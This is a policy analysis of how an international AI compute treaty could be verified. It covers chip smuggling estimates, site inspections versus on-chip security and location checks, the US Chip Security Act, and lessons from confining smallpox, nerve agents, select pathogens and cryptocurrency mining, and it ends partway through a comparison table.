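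Rahman finds that technical countermeasures are not enough on their own, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and short-notice inspections, combined with ordinary intelligence work, would restore much of the check. A scattered project needs more equipment, premises and staff than a single data center, which gives investigators more chances to discover it. These measures would work better against companies and criminal groups than against governments. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because a programme in one country cannot easily reach or protect people working on another country's secret project.

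### Consumer graphics cards

There are many gaming cards, and no current proposal would bring them into licensed sites one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them. The best gaming cards may offer better value for AI work than data center chips, but large companies do not use them at scale, for legal and practical reasons. Aarne and Petrie also think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a near-frontier model across many home computers.

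One proposal to make misuse by small malicious groups harder is a small tax on features such as fast networking in new graphics cards, so that manufacturers would sell most gamers a card that is hard to build into a cluster. Games consoles similarly make it difficult to run arbitrary software. The tax would take years to affect the cards in circulation, and a group that needed only a few could keep using old ones.

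### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in violation of American export rules. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

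Trade statistics are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This gap is weaker evidence than an indictment, because two countries can record the same goods differently for innocent reasons.

A site rule would be hard to apply because the sales records end with a buyer who no longer has the chips. The Chinese government could still find many of them in commercial data centers if it wanted to. Under a treaty that included China, some could still escape if China didn't declare them all. If it declared 99% of 660,000, the remaining 6,600 could together reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. Owners might be more willing to come forward if both governments promised not to punish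 past purchases.

### Countries outside the scheme

Scher and colleagues propose that treaty members generally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Members could also stop renting computing power to them. The ban could work for new chips if the main suppliers took part. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most advanced AI chips but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and open to inspection without formally joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

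A sales ban would not affect chips already abroad. About 18% of the AI capacity sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If the same share applied to the existing stock, that would be about 3.6 million H100-equivalents. American companies own some of this capacity, so the US government could regulate them directly. For the rest, members would have to use trade benefits, sanctions or force, which is the draft treaty's last resort.

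The gap would be much wider if the United States and its allies ran the scheme without China, which has its own emerging chip industry. Chinese factories could supply sites that no outside inspector would visit. A secret factory elsewhere is a more distant worry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today for frontier chips, but think it would be more feasible if dangerous models came to need only simpler hardware. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the small clusters it would supply.

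### Better algorithms make the target smaller

The training limit that the authorities want to enforce determines how small a cluster they must be able to find. The figures below assume the same speed per chip as before and one kilowatt of power per chip.

| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | Chance of detection from outside, without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty) | 32 | 32 kilowatts | Almost none |
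| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 320 | 320 kilowatts | Very low |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (*A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human*) | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | High |

As algorithms improve, a given capability requires less computing and moves up this table. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing required falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability moves up one row about every two years. A model that today requires 32,000 H100s and a site visible from space would require about 3,600 H100s after two years, which is in the range where the classifier evidence ends.

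A ban on research into better algorithms would slow this down but probably not stop it. Rahman, drawing on correspondence with Scher's team, assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, moving up one row would take almost six years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress. Another such invention could make a previously adequate search inadequate within a month.

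More efficient hardware has a similar effect, because satellites and meters detect heat and power, not computing. Newer chips use less power for the same work. Four thousand of Nvidia's B200s match 10,000 H100s. Each B200 is rated at about 1,000 watts and each H100 at 700, so the site would need less than 6 megawatts with B200s instead of 10 with H100s. Legacy chips are easier to find in this respect, and A100s are easier still because they use even more power for the same computing.

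### Which goals can tolerate leaks?

Export controls meant to slow a rival can do some good even when many chips are smuggled past them, because each smuggled chip undoes only a small part of the effect. Chip smuggling into China has made the American controls much less effective, but not worthless.

Aarne and Petrie make a broader case for tolerating leaks. They argue that governing the largest developers may be enough, because their lead lets them build defences. Chip ownership is concentrated enough to make this practical. Leaked chips would also become a smaller share of the world total as capacity grows. A hidden stock of a million H100-equivalents would be about 5% of the total at the end of 2025, but less than 1% within two years if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year.

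The argument depends on defences being ready in time. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may act before then, even where defenders would eventually win, and that some dangers, possibly including biological weapons, may have no affordable defence. Governing the largest developers also does little to prevent small-scale misuse, especially if a company publishes a dangerous model.

A treaty that forbids even one training run above a low limit can tolerate almost no escaped chips. Negotiators could instead set the limit high enough to verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. For AI, a comparable limit would be near 10²⁷ FLOP, which would protect against a secret project on the scale of a large data center but allow much of the training that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

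Governments must also trust each other enough to stay in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie warn that checking only selected data centers would leave each side worried about hidden ones, and that an AI race could continue in secret. How much a hidden site matters depends on what everyone else is doing. If other developers keep building more powerful models, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 6% of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025, and its owner would probably fall behind. If every other country had stopped large training runs, the same cluster could train the most powerful new model in the world.

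## Can site oversight replace mechanisms built into chips?

For AI chips already in circulation, site oversight does most jobs better than on-chip mechanisms, largely because those chips have so little built-in security. Its two serious weaknesses are that a chip still works after it leaves the site and that a government that controls the site can lock inspectors out. On-chip mechanisms could in principle address both, but only if they could withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

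### Eight jobs compared

The comparison below is for legacy chips such as the H100, with the tools available in December 2026.

| Job | Site oversight | On-chip mechanism | Which does better now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a chip | Places it in a particular rack | Places it in a region | Site oversight, but network checks cost less for scattered chips |
| Counting chips | Inspectors sample the hardware | Chips answer a roll call, if switched on and connected | Site oversight |
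| Detecting tampering | Inspectors examine seals and circuit boards | The chip checks its own firmware | Site oversight |
| Verifying workloads | Power readings, network traffic, reruns | Signed records of the chip's activity | Neither |
| Limiting cluster size | Slow cables between groups of chips | Chips refuse to link with others | Site oversight |
| Disabling a chip | Cut the power | Withhold an operating licence | Site oversight, while the chip stays there |
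| Protecting secrets | Visitors may see too much | The chip reveals only agreed facts | On-chip mechanism, for location only |
| Checking a government suspected of cheating | The government can shut inspectors out | The government can take the chips apart | Neither, though inspectors give a clearer warning |

**Locating a chip.** An inspector who reads a chip's serial number knows exactly where the chip is, while a timed network check gives a rough position without anyone travelling. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a challenge and receives a signed answer 2 milliseconds later. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so, allowing for the round trip, whatever answered is no more than about 200 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

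*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes critics' objection that owners could fool location checks with virtual private networks, proxies or artificial delays. This is a good objection to a check that reads the location from data sent with the connection, but it is much weaker against a timed check, because a detour through another computer delays the answer. Copying the chip's secret key is a more serious attack, since a cheap computer in Singapore could then answer in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem for location checks.

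Network checks are much cheaper, though. CSIS estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, the servers would cost between 70 cents and $3.50 per chip per year. Sampling the chips at a site with 10,000 takes about one inspector's time, or $30 per chip at the salary assumed earlier. But the server network did not exist when CSIS made its estimate.

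**Counting chips.** A chip's failure to respond is weak evidence that it is gone, but an inspector can go and look. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centers have no outside connection. If 5% of the chips at a 10,000-chip site were idle or under repair, 500 would not respond, and 17 stolen ones would not stand out.

**Detecting tampering.** A chip may still give the right answers after an attacker replaces its firmware, so someone has to examine it. CNAS suggests that occasional inspections could be enough for chips on which tampering leaves a permanent mark. Legacy chips lack this protection, so inspectors have to rely on seals on the server case. A broken seal shows that someone opened the case but not what they did inside, so inspectors would also have to compare the board with a known good one.

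**Verifying workloads.** Power sensors have given promising results in experiments on single chips, but nobody has shown that they work across a large site whose owner is trying to cheat. On-chip records would be more direct evidence, but on legacy chips they would depend on firmware that the owner has had years to study. Knowing a chip's location does not help much because, as CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

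Inspectors can enforce a limit on cluster size today by checking the cables that connect the chips. Enforcing the limit in hardware would require chips that block connections to unapproved chips, which takes a security processor that legacy chips lack.

**Disabling a chip.** Cutting the power also works on chips of any age, but it may stop every customer's chips in the building. An operating licence could stop one customer's chips and leave the rest running.

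**Protecting secrets.** On-chip checks protect an owner's secrets better than inspections do. A chip's timed answer reveals roughly where it is and nothing about the work on it, while an inspector walks past the racks and could see more. But owners may distrust the chip too. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after claims that someone could track or disable it remotely. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed. CSIS also warns that any feature that reports to an outside server gives attackers another way in.

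Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator may be a well-resourced state. Such a state could expel inspectors from a site, or have a laboratory practise on a few hundred chips until it could forge their responses. Inspectors have one advantage in that case, because everyone would notice their expulsion, whereas a successful forgery would look like compliance.

### How long would better chips take?

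In January 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms could add adequate hardware security to AI chips with 18 months to four years of technical effort. Most of the work would be hardening functions already in commercial use, such as those that block unauthorised apps on an iPhone or let Google check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers.

Scher and colleagues use a longer estimate from the same research, two to five years. It assumes a state that would try to cheat secretly but would face major consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress towards the stronger version, so they counted the full two to five years from then.

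Once a mechanism has been developed, replacing the world's chips with secure ones might take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting existing chips would take one to two years if governments were already tracking them. On those figures, a government that started in December 2026 could have secure retrofits in place between late 2029 and late 2033.

Most of the visible progress since 2024 has been in locating chips. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a briefing by supporters of a bill on exported chips, reports working prototypes of timed location checks on Nvidia hardware. In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's tracking measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).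 The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign cloud companies, which weakens the association's objection as it applies to basic monitoring. But software that helps an honest operator track its chips is much easier to build than a mechanism that a dishonest operator cannot defeat, so the progress so far gives little reason to change the two-to-five-year estimate.

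### Retrofitting the chips that exist

Governments could improve legacy chips in several ways while they waited for secure new ones.

| Option | Works on legacy chips? | Estimated time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check in software or firmware | Yes, if the chip has a usable secret key | Months | Owners may copy the key |
| Operating licence in firmware | Yes, with limited security | Months for an early version | Owners may refuse or reverse the update |
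| Security device added to the server | Yes | Under two years to design and test, then one to two years to install | Owners may separate the device from the chip |
| Stronger security inside new chips | No | 18 months to four years, then years of replacement | Old chips keep working |

The manufacturer would sign a firmware update that adds an operating licence, and the chip would check the signature before installing it. CNAS proposes early versions for chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. The seller can install the update on these chips before shipment.

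The owner of a legacy chip already has the hardware and can decline to install licensing firmware. A manufacturer could withhold technical support from owners who refused, but that would not worry someone who planned to break the rules. An owner who accepted might later restore the old firmware unless the chip could block older versions. Inspectors could solve part of this by watching the installation and checking the version at each visit. A firmware licence is therefore more useful at a monitored site than on a chip whose location nobody knows.

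Sites with no outside connection would need someone to deliver new licences on a storage device. This is workable at a defence laboratory with 200 chips and a monthly renewal. Licensing also creates a new risk, because a failure in the licensing service could stop everyone's systems, including a hospital's.

Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip. Depending on the design, it could report the chip's location, save copies of its memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it.

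The main difficulty is keeping the location device attached to the chip. The device proves only its own location, so a thief could leave it in the rack and take the chip. The design therefore needs a sealed enclosure around both, and the strongest version would destroy the chip if someone broke in.

Sealing whole servers would require fewer devices than sealing single chips. The hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s would need 1,250. But the eight chips in each server give off about 5.6 kilowatts of heat at full power, and the enclosure has to release that heat without leaving an opening for tools. Technicians also have to replace failed parts. If each server needed one repair a year, inspectors would have to reopen and reseal three or four enclosures a day at that site.

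Relocation is a convenient time to retrofit the servers, because the chips are already offline and technicians are handling every server. A cluster of 1,000 H100s has 125 servers. If fitting and testing a device took half a day per server, seven technicians could finish in nine working days, within the two weeks of downtime assumed earlier.

The draft treaty, however, would require small clusters to move into declared facilities within 120 days, long before the device would be ready. Governments could install updated firmware and seals during the move and add the device later, but this would require a second shutdown. Most capacity would not move, so technicians would have to visit the large sites anyway. Consolidation would help retrofitting mainly by putting the small clusters, which are the hardest to find and visit, in a few known buildings.

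### Substitutes or complements?

Scher and colleagues think consolidation is currently the only feasible way to control existing chips, short of destroying them. They do not regard it as permanent, because owners would no longer have to keep chips in declared places if the chips became secure enough to monitor remotely. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access.

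Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to arguing that site oversight is enough. They expect governments to keep monitored sites compliant even under a very low training limit, with shutdown as the last resort.

Their argument is persuasive on shutdown, but it does not show that site oversight can replace on-chip mechanisms:

- **They include on-chip mechanisms.** Their regime combines cameras, sensors and reruns with security features inside the chips.
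- **They leave out the hardest chips.** They restrict the argument to AI accelerators in a way that excludes legacy chips without built-in security. They leave open whether methods that work from outside the chip could fill the gap.
- **They consider only technical feasibility.** They do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. An inspector can cut the power at a foreign site only while the host government allows it.

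The case for replacing mechanisms built into chips with site oversight is strongest when the aim is to keep legacy chips switched off, and much weaker when owners want to use them for permitted work, which is the reason for keeping them.

On-chip mechanisms cannot replace site oversight either, at least at first. Aarne and Petrie, who favour such mechanisms, would still have an international body keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. A mechanism built into a chip can help verify facts about that chip but cannot detect older chips nearby. Someone would also have to oversee production, because an attacker could weaken the mechanism in the factory. CNAS likewise expects its mechanisms to need ownership records and some inspections.

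Rival governments would also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and think a hidden flaw in a chip's physical defences might be even harder to find. One of their solutions is to fit two security processors, each made by a different bloc, and lock the device if their outputs disagree. The same blocs could build separate enclosures, one inside the other. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% of the chip's price to 10%, which they consider tolerable. But negotiating and building such a system would take years, and governments would have to rely on inspectors in the meantime.

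Each approach also reduces the work the other requires. Without on-chip checks, inspectors at a 10,000-chip site must sample about 1,600 chips to detect a loss of 17 with 95% confidence. If 9,500 chips return trustworthy responses and 500 don't respond, the missing chips must be among those 500, and checking 80 of them gives the same confidence. Inspectors would still examine some of the chips that responded, in case someone had copied their keys, but the work could fall by well over half.

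### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has come close to treating inspections and on-chip checks as interchangeable. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips. An early text published by the House China Select Committee defined a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, without giving examples. A redraft submitted to the House Rules Committee added periodic on-site audits as an example.

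The most detailed public version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman offered to the annual defense bill in June. It would require exported data-center chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted them. Three methods qualify by name:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
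- timed location checks through a trusted server

The department could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

Supporters present the audits as a solution for offline sites. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* mentions air-gapped data centers, whose chips cannot answer an outside server. This is a sensible use of site oversight, and it answers one of the critics' main objections to location tracking. But the audits do not help with monitoring workloads, because an auditor can satisfy the bill by finding every chip in its rack, whatever the chips are computing.

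In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound. An operator that knew auditors came every January could send 1,000 H100s elsewhere in February and bring them back 11 months later. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips could perform almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than eight times the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. The bill's wording would allow the Commerce Department to fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its regulations.

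Commerce would probably not conduct many audits itself. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's official cost estimate, projects that the bill would require ten employees and cost $12 million through 2031. These employees would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Even if all ten only inspected chips, at 1,000 each per year, they would examine 10,000 a year. Companies would therefore have to prove that their own chips were in place, which creates the same conflict of interest as when cloud providers check their own customers.

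The bill would do little about most legacy chips. Huizenga's version does not apply to chips in the United States, so it would not cover the university with 64 H100s in its basement. Abroad, the requirement takes effect when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a country. An H100 that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2023 would not need a mechanism as long as its owner and use stayed the same. The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to verify the location of chips already abroad and keep a record of them.

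The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, features that confine a chip to an area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Its timetable is also slow. Commerce would have one year from enactment to impose the first requirements and two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until December 2030.

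As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill by mid-October. Support for chip controls grew after the Nvidia scandal in November, when House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus on limiting exports to China, as Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported.

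On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the final defense package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and negotiators might release the text within days, Faisal writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The negotiators could still change the details. Congress passes a defense bill every year, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in it because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). An advocate of the bills was more cautious, putting the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

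### Stolen and seized chips

Site oversight has the least control over chips that are removed from the site. If a thief took H100s from a licensed data center, a broken seal and a camera recording might show when they left. But the chips would still work in any compatible server, and the authorities would again have to search for a hidden cluster.

The Chip Security Act would not stop stolen chips from working. A location check might reveal a stolen chip that responded from the wrong country, but if the thief kept it offline, the check would show only that the chip was missing, which inspectors would already know.

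An operating licence would be much more effective, because the chip would stop when its allowance ran out. But the allowance would have to be small. A thousand stolen H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so a monthly licence would expire too late. A weekly licence would limit them to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A firmware licence on legacy chips might delay an ordinary thief, but a capable state could probably remove it.

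Seizure by the host government is more dangerous than theft, because the government would get a working data center along with the chips. If it took over the site with 10,000 H100s and expelled the inspectors, it could complete a banned training run in 28 hours. Slow connections between groups of chips would delay the run somewhat, since the government would first have to install faster ones. Licences would have to expire within about a day to prevent the run, and the government might have prepared a way around them. The other governments would know about the seizure almost immediately, but they could not disable legacy chips remotely, so they would have to respond with sanctions or force.

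## Have other goods been confined to licensed sites, and did it work?

Governments have often tried to confine dangerous or troublesome goods to approved places, with very different results. Between 1975 and 1983, the number of laboratories known to hold smallpox virus fell from about 75 to two, although nobody could force them to give it up. Iran has required licences for cryptocurrency mining since 2019, yet an Iranian official estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of the machines were unlicensed. The difference depended much more on how many holders there were and what they gained by keeping the goods than on how strict the rules were.

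### Smallpox virus

In the early 1970s, many laboratories kept smallpox virus in their freezers because they needed a known sample to compare with suspected cases. Once the disease had almost disappeared, these samples became a possible source of new outbreaks, so the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to find out who had them. According to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, WHO's history of the campaign, WHO wrote to governments and to 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical journals for anyone who had published on the virus. Of 181 governments, 176 replied. About one laboratory in 11 had the virus.

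WHO asked laboratories holding smallpox virus to destroy their samples or send them to a centre in Atlanta or Moscow, and 57 had done so by July 1977. In 1978, an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, began ten months after the last natural case, and the publicity persuaded several reluctant directors to comply. Thirteen laboratories still had the virus at the end of that year, seven a year later and two at the end of 1983. South Africa's health ministry was among the last to object. It lost its main argument once scientists had copied the virus's DNA in fragments, which gave researchers something safer to study.

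WHO inspects the two remaining smallpox virus sites every two years. One is still in Atlanta, and the other is now in Koltsovo, Siberia. Confinement was meant to be temporary. In 1996 governments decided to destroy the last stocks in June 1999, but according to WHO, they have kept the virus for research.

The survey relied on laboratories knowing what was in their freezers, and some did not. Several told WHO in good faith that they had no virus and later found some. Forgotten samples turned up in California and Tanzania in 1979. In July 2014, US Food and Drug Administration researchers found vials labelled "variola", the virus's scientific name, on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. The vials were in a cardboard box in an unsecured refrigerator, according to Scientific American's *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH*. Government scientists later grew live virus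 from two of the six vials.

WHO also had to trust the two host governments. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote after emigrating that the programme had produced smallpox virus as a weapon. If he was right, one of those governments was misusing the virus while every other country gave up its stocks.

### Nerve agents and other Schedule 1 chemicals

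The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, puts its tightest limits on "Schedule 1" chemicals, which include sarin and mustard gas and have few peaceful uses. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits a country to one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. The country must normally make them at one small plant, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres and no production line set up to run continuously. This works like a limit on cluster size, because small equipment slows production of a large forbidden batch.

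A country may also approve a few other facilities to make up to 10 kilograms a year each. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare that production. The convention therefore exempts activity below a set size, as the draft AI treaty does.

At the end of 2024 there were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 countries, according to the OPCW (2025), which enforces the convention. Its inspectors visited 11 of them that year and spent an average of 21 inspector-days on each. They visited only 3% of the 4,441 general chemical plants open to inspection, for about eight inspector-days each. The OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025) lists rival governments, including the United States, China, Iran, India and Pakistan, among the 21 countries that submitted their Schedule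 1 plans for 2026 on time.

Small numbers also make the records much easier to check. When a chemical crosses a border, both countries report the transfer, and the OPCW compares the reports. For 2023, both countries had reported 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers. For less dangerous chemicals, the reports did not match for 567 of 807 transfers above the reporting threshold. Many of these discrepancies are probably clerical, but a real diversion would be hard to notice among so many. A register of AI chips that relied on buyers' and sellers' reports could have the same problem.

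The system did much worse against a government that hid part of its programme. Syria joined in 2013, and the OPCW later verified that all 27 declared production facilities, and all the declared chemicals removed from the country, had been destroyed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and many munitions.

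Inspectors gained much better access only after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the programme, in addition to the 26 Syria declared. In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. At another location, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the new authorities opened an investigation.

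Like the draft AI treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no government had requested one through 2024. Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The OPCW did investigate in Syria, using other procedures. Still, a right that governments hesitate to use for chemical weapons may not do much to deter people from hiding AI chips.

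### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group used a forged laboratory letterhead to open an account with a supplier of microbes, then ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. Police found them unopened in his car. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud, because no law prohibited him from acquiring the bacteria (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). From 1997, American laboratories had to register if they sent or received any pathogen or toxin on an official list of "select agents", but not if they only kept what they already had.

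That gap mattered in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores that killed five people. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory with anthrax, and the list it got was probably incomplete. The Chip Security Act has a similar gap for chips that are not moved.

Congress closed the gap for pathogens in 2002 by regulating possession itself. Officials prepared to send forms to about 190,000 facilities, according to *Required Notification of Possession/Non-Possession of Select Agents Deadline*, a notice from the biotechnology trade association BIO. Facilities had about two months to report any listed human pathogens or toxins. Those that had any then had to register, destroy them, or transfer them to a registered laboratory.

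The programme's annual reports go back only to 2015, so they do not show how many laboratories gave up their stocks at the start. The number of registered facilities later fell from over 400 at the end of 2012, according to Morse, to 230 at the end of 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The number of people approved to use the agents fell from more than 13,000 to 8,902. Some of the decline came from regulators removing agents from the list, so these figures do not measure how many laboratories found the rules too burdensome. In 2024, three facilities withdrew because they no longer needed the agents, and seven new ones registered.

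The programme supervises registered laboratories closely. The FBI checks everyone who wants access, and the programme barred 18 people in 2024. It made 196 inspections that year, almost one per facility, and did not suspend or revoke any registrations. The programme reports that since 2003, work with these agents at regulated sites has killed no laboratory workers and made no member of the public ill.

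Morse cites a warning by two microbiologists, Casadevall and Relman, that the rules could hinder work on treatments and vaccines and so leave the country more vulnerable. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias and colleagues, 2010) found that scientists kept publishing on anthrax and Ebola, but that each paper took two to five times as much research money as before. The rules were probably not the only reason, since funding rose sharply after 2001 and new laboratories take years to produce results. Federal agencies have also added stricter requirements of their own, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes.

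Giving up a stock can also mean losing scientifically useful material. Iowa State University destroyed its old collection of anthrax strains in October 2001, partly to avoid guarding it. Some scientists later regretted this because the strains might have helped investigators trace the anthrax used in that year's letter attacks.

Registration did not cover every stock of listed agents. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites an official count of at least 100 discoveries of these agents at unregistered facilities since 2003. In the Federal Register (2024), regulators proposed making it compulsory to report such discoveries. Registration also does not guarantee that the people inside a facility can be trusted. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at an army laboratory, the type of institution that a licensing system approves.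 He died before he could be tried.

### Cryptocurrency mining in Kazakhstan and Iran

Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers around the clock, competing to earn coins such as bitcoin by solving numerical puzzles. These machines are the closest parallel to AI chips because they too are computing equipment that uses a lot of power, earns money for its owner and can be moved by truck.

When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners moved to neighbouring Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheap. That August, Kazakhstan had about 18% of the world's bitcoin mining, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Its energy ministry estimated that registered miners were using about 600 megawatts and unregistered ones about 1,200, so about two-thirds of mining, measured by power use, was outside official oversight.

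Kazakhstan began to run short of power. In early 2022 the president ordered officials to find every cryptocurrency mining site and check its taxes and customs papers. By mid-March the authorities had announced that 106 sites had closed, 51 of them voluntarily. Some miners took their machines abroad, and the country's share of world mining had already fallen to 13% by January.

A law that took effect in 2023 then limited mining to licence holders. One type of licence is for companies that own a suitable data center, and the other is for people who keep their own machines in a licensed company's data center. The second arrangement is much like the hosting contract that would let a university keep title to its AI chips. The government had issued more than 80 licences by 2025. Licensed miners can generally buy power from the national grid only when there is a surplus, so miners with a secret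 supply have an advantage. In 2025 investigators announced that utility employees in the east of the country had been selling miners electricity meant for the public. Power records are a poor way to find hidden sites if the people who keep the records are helping the miners.

Iran's rules gave cryptocurrency miners an even stronger reason to hide. In 2019 the government legalised mining for operators with a licence from the industry ministry, and required mining sites to be at least 30 kilometres from provincial capitals. Licensed miners had to pay much more for electricity than households and ordinary businesses, whose power is heavily subsidised, and had to switch off during power shortages. An unlicensed miner could plug a machine in at home, in a workshop or on a farm and pay the subsidised price.

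In May 2021 Iranian President Hassan Rouhani said that about 85% of the country's cryptocurrency mining was unlicensed, and banned all mining for four months. The state power company, Tavanir, searched for hidden machines using consumption records, inspections and paid informants. By January 2021 it had already closed 1,620 sites with a combined load of 250 megawatts. These sites averaged about 150 kilowatts, roughly the power needed for 100 H100s and their servers. A utility can therefore find some sites of that size, even though a 100-kilowatt load does not stand out among ordinary businesses.

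Tavanir, Iran's state power company, found far too few of the unlicensed cryptocurrency mining machines. In 2024 it was offering informants about $20 for each machine they reported, which a modern machine could earn in about a week. In October 2025 the head of Tehran's electricity distributor estimated that Iran had 427,000 active machines using 1,400 megawatts, more than 95% of them unlicensed. Officials can only guess how many machines are hidden, but their estimates suggest that most mining was still unlicensed after six years of licensing.

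China, a stronger state, also had trouble enforcing its 2021 ban on bitcoin mining. Its recorded share of mining fell to zero after the ban but was back above 20% by September. The Cambridge researchers suspected that underground miners had at first disguised their locations. Their method relies on internet addresses, which miners can fake, so the exact share is uncertain.

### Which conditions do AI chips share?

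The table compares the four cases with AI chips, using the earlier estimate of how many small clusters would have to move under the draft treaty.

| Goods | Holders | Ease of hiding | Demand | Inspection power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | About 75 laboratories in 1975 | Very easy: a vial in a freezer | Almost none once the disease was gone | Persuasion at first, later WHO visits | Two declared sites; a few forgotten stocks |
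| Schedule 1 chemicals | 28 facilities in 24 countries | Easy for a government | Very small | Regular international inspections | Good control of declared sites; failure in Syria |
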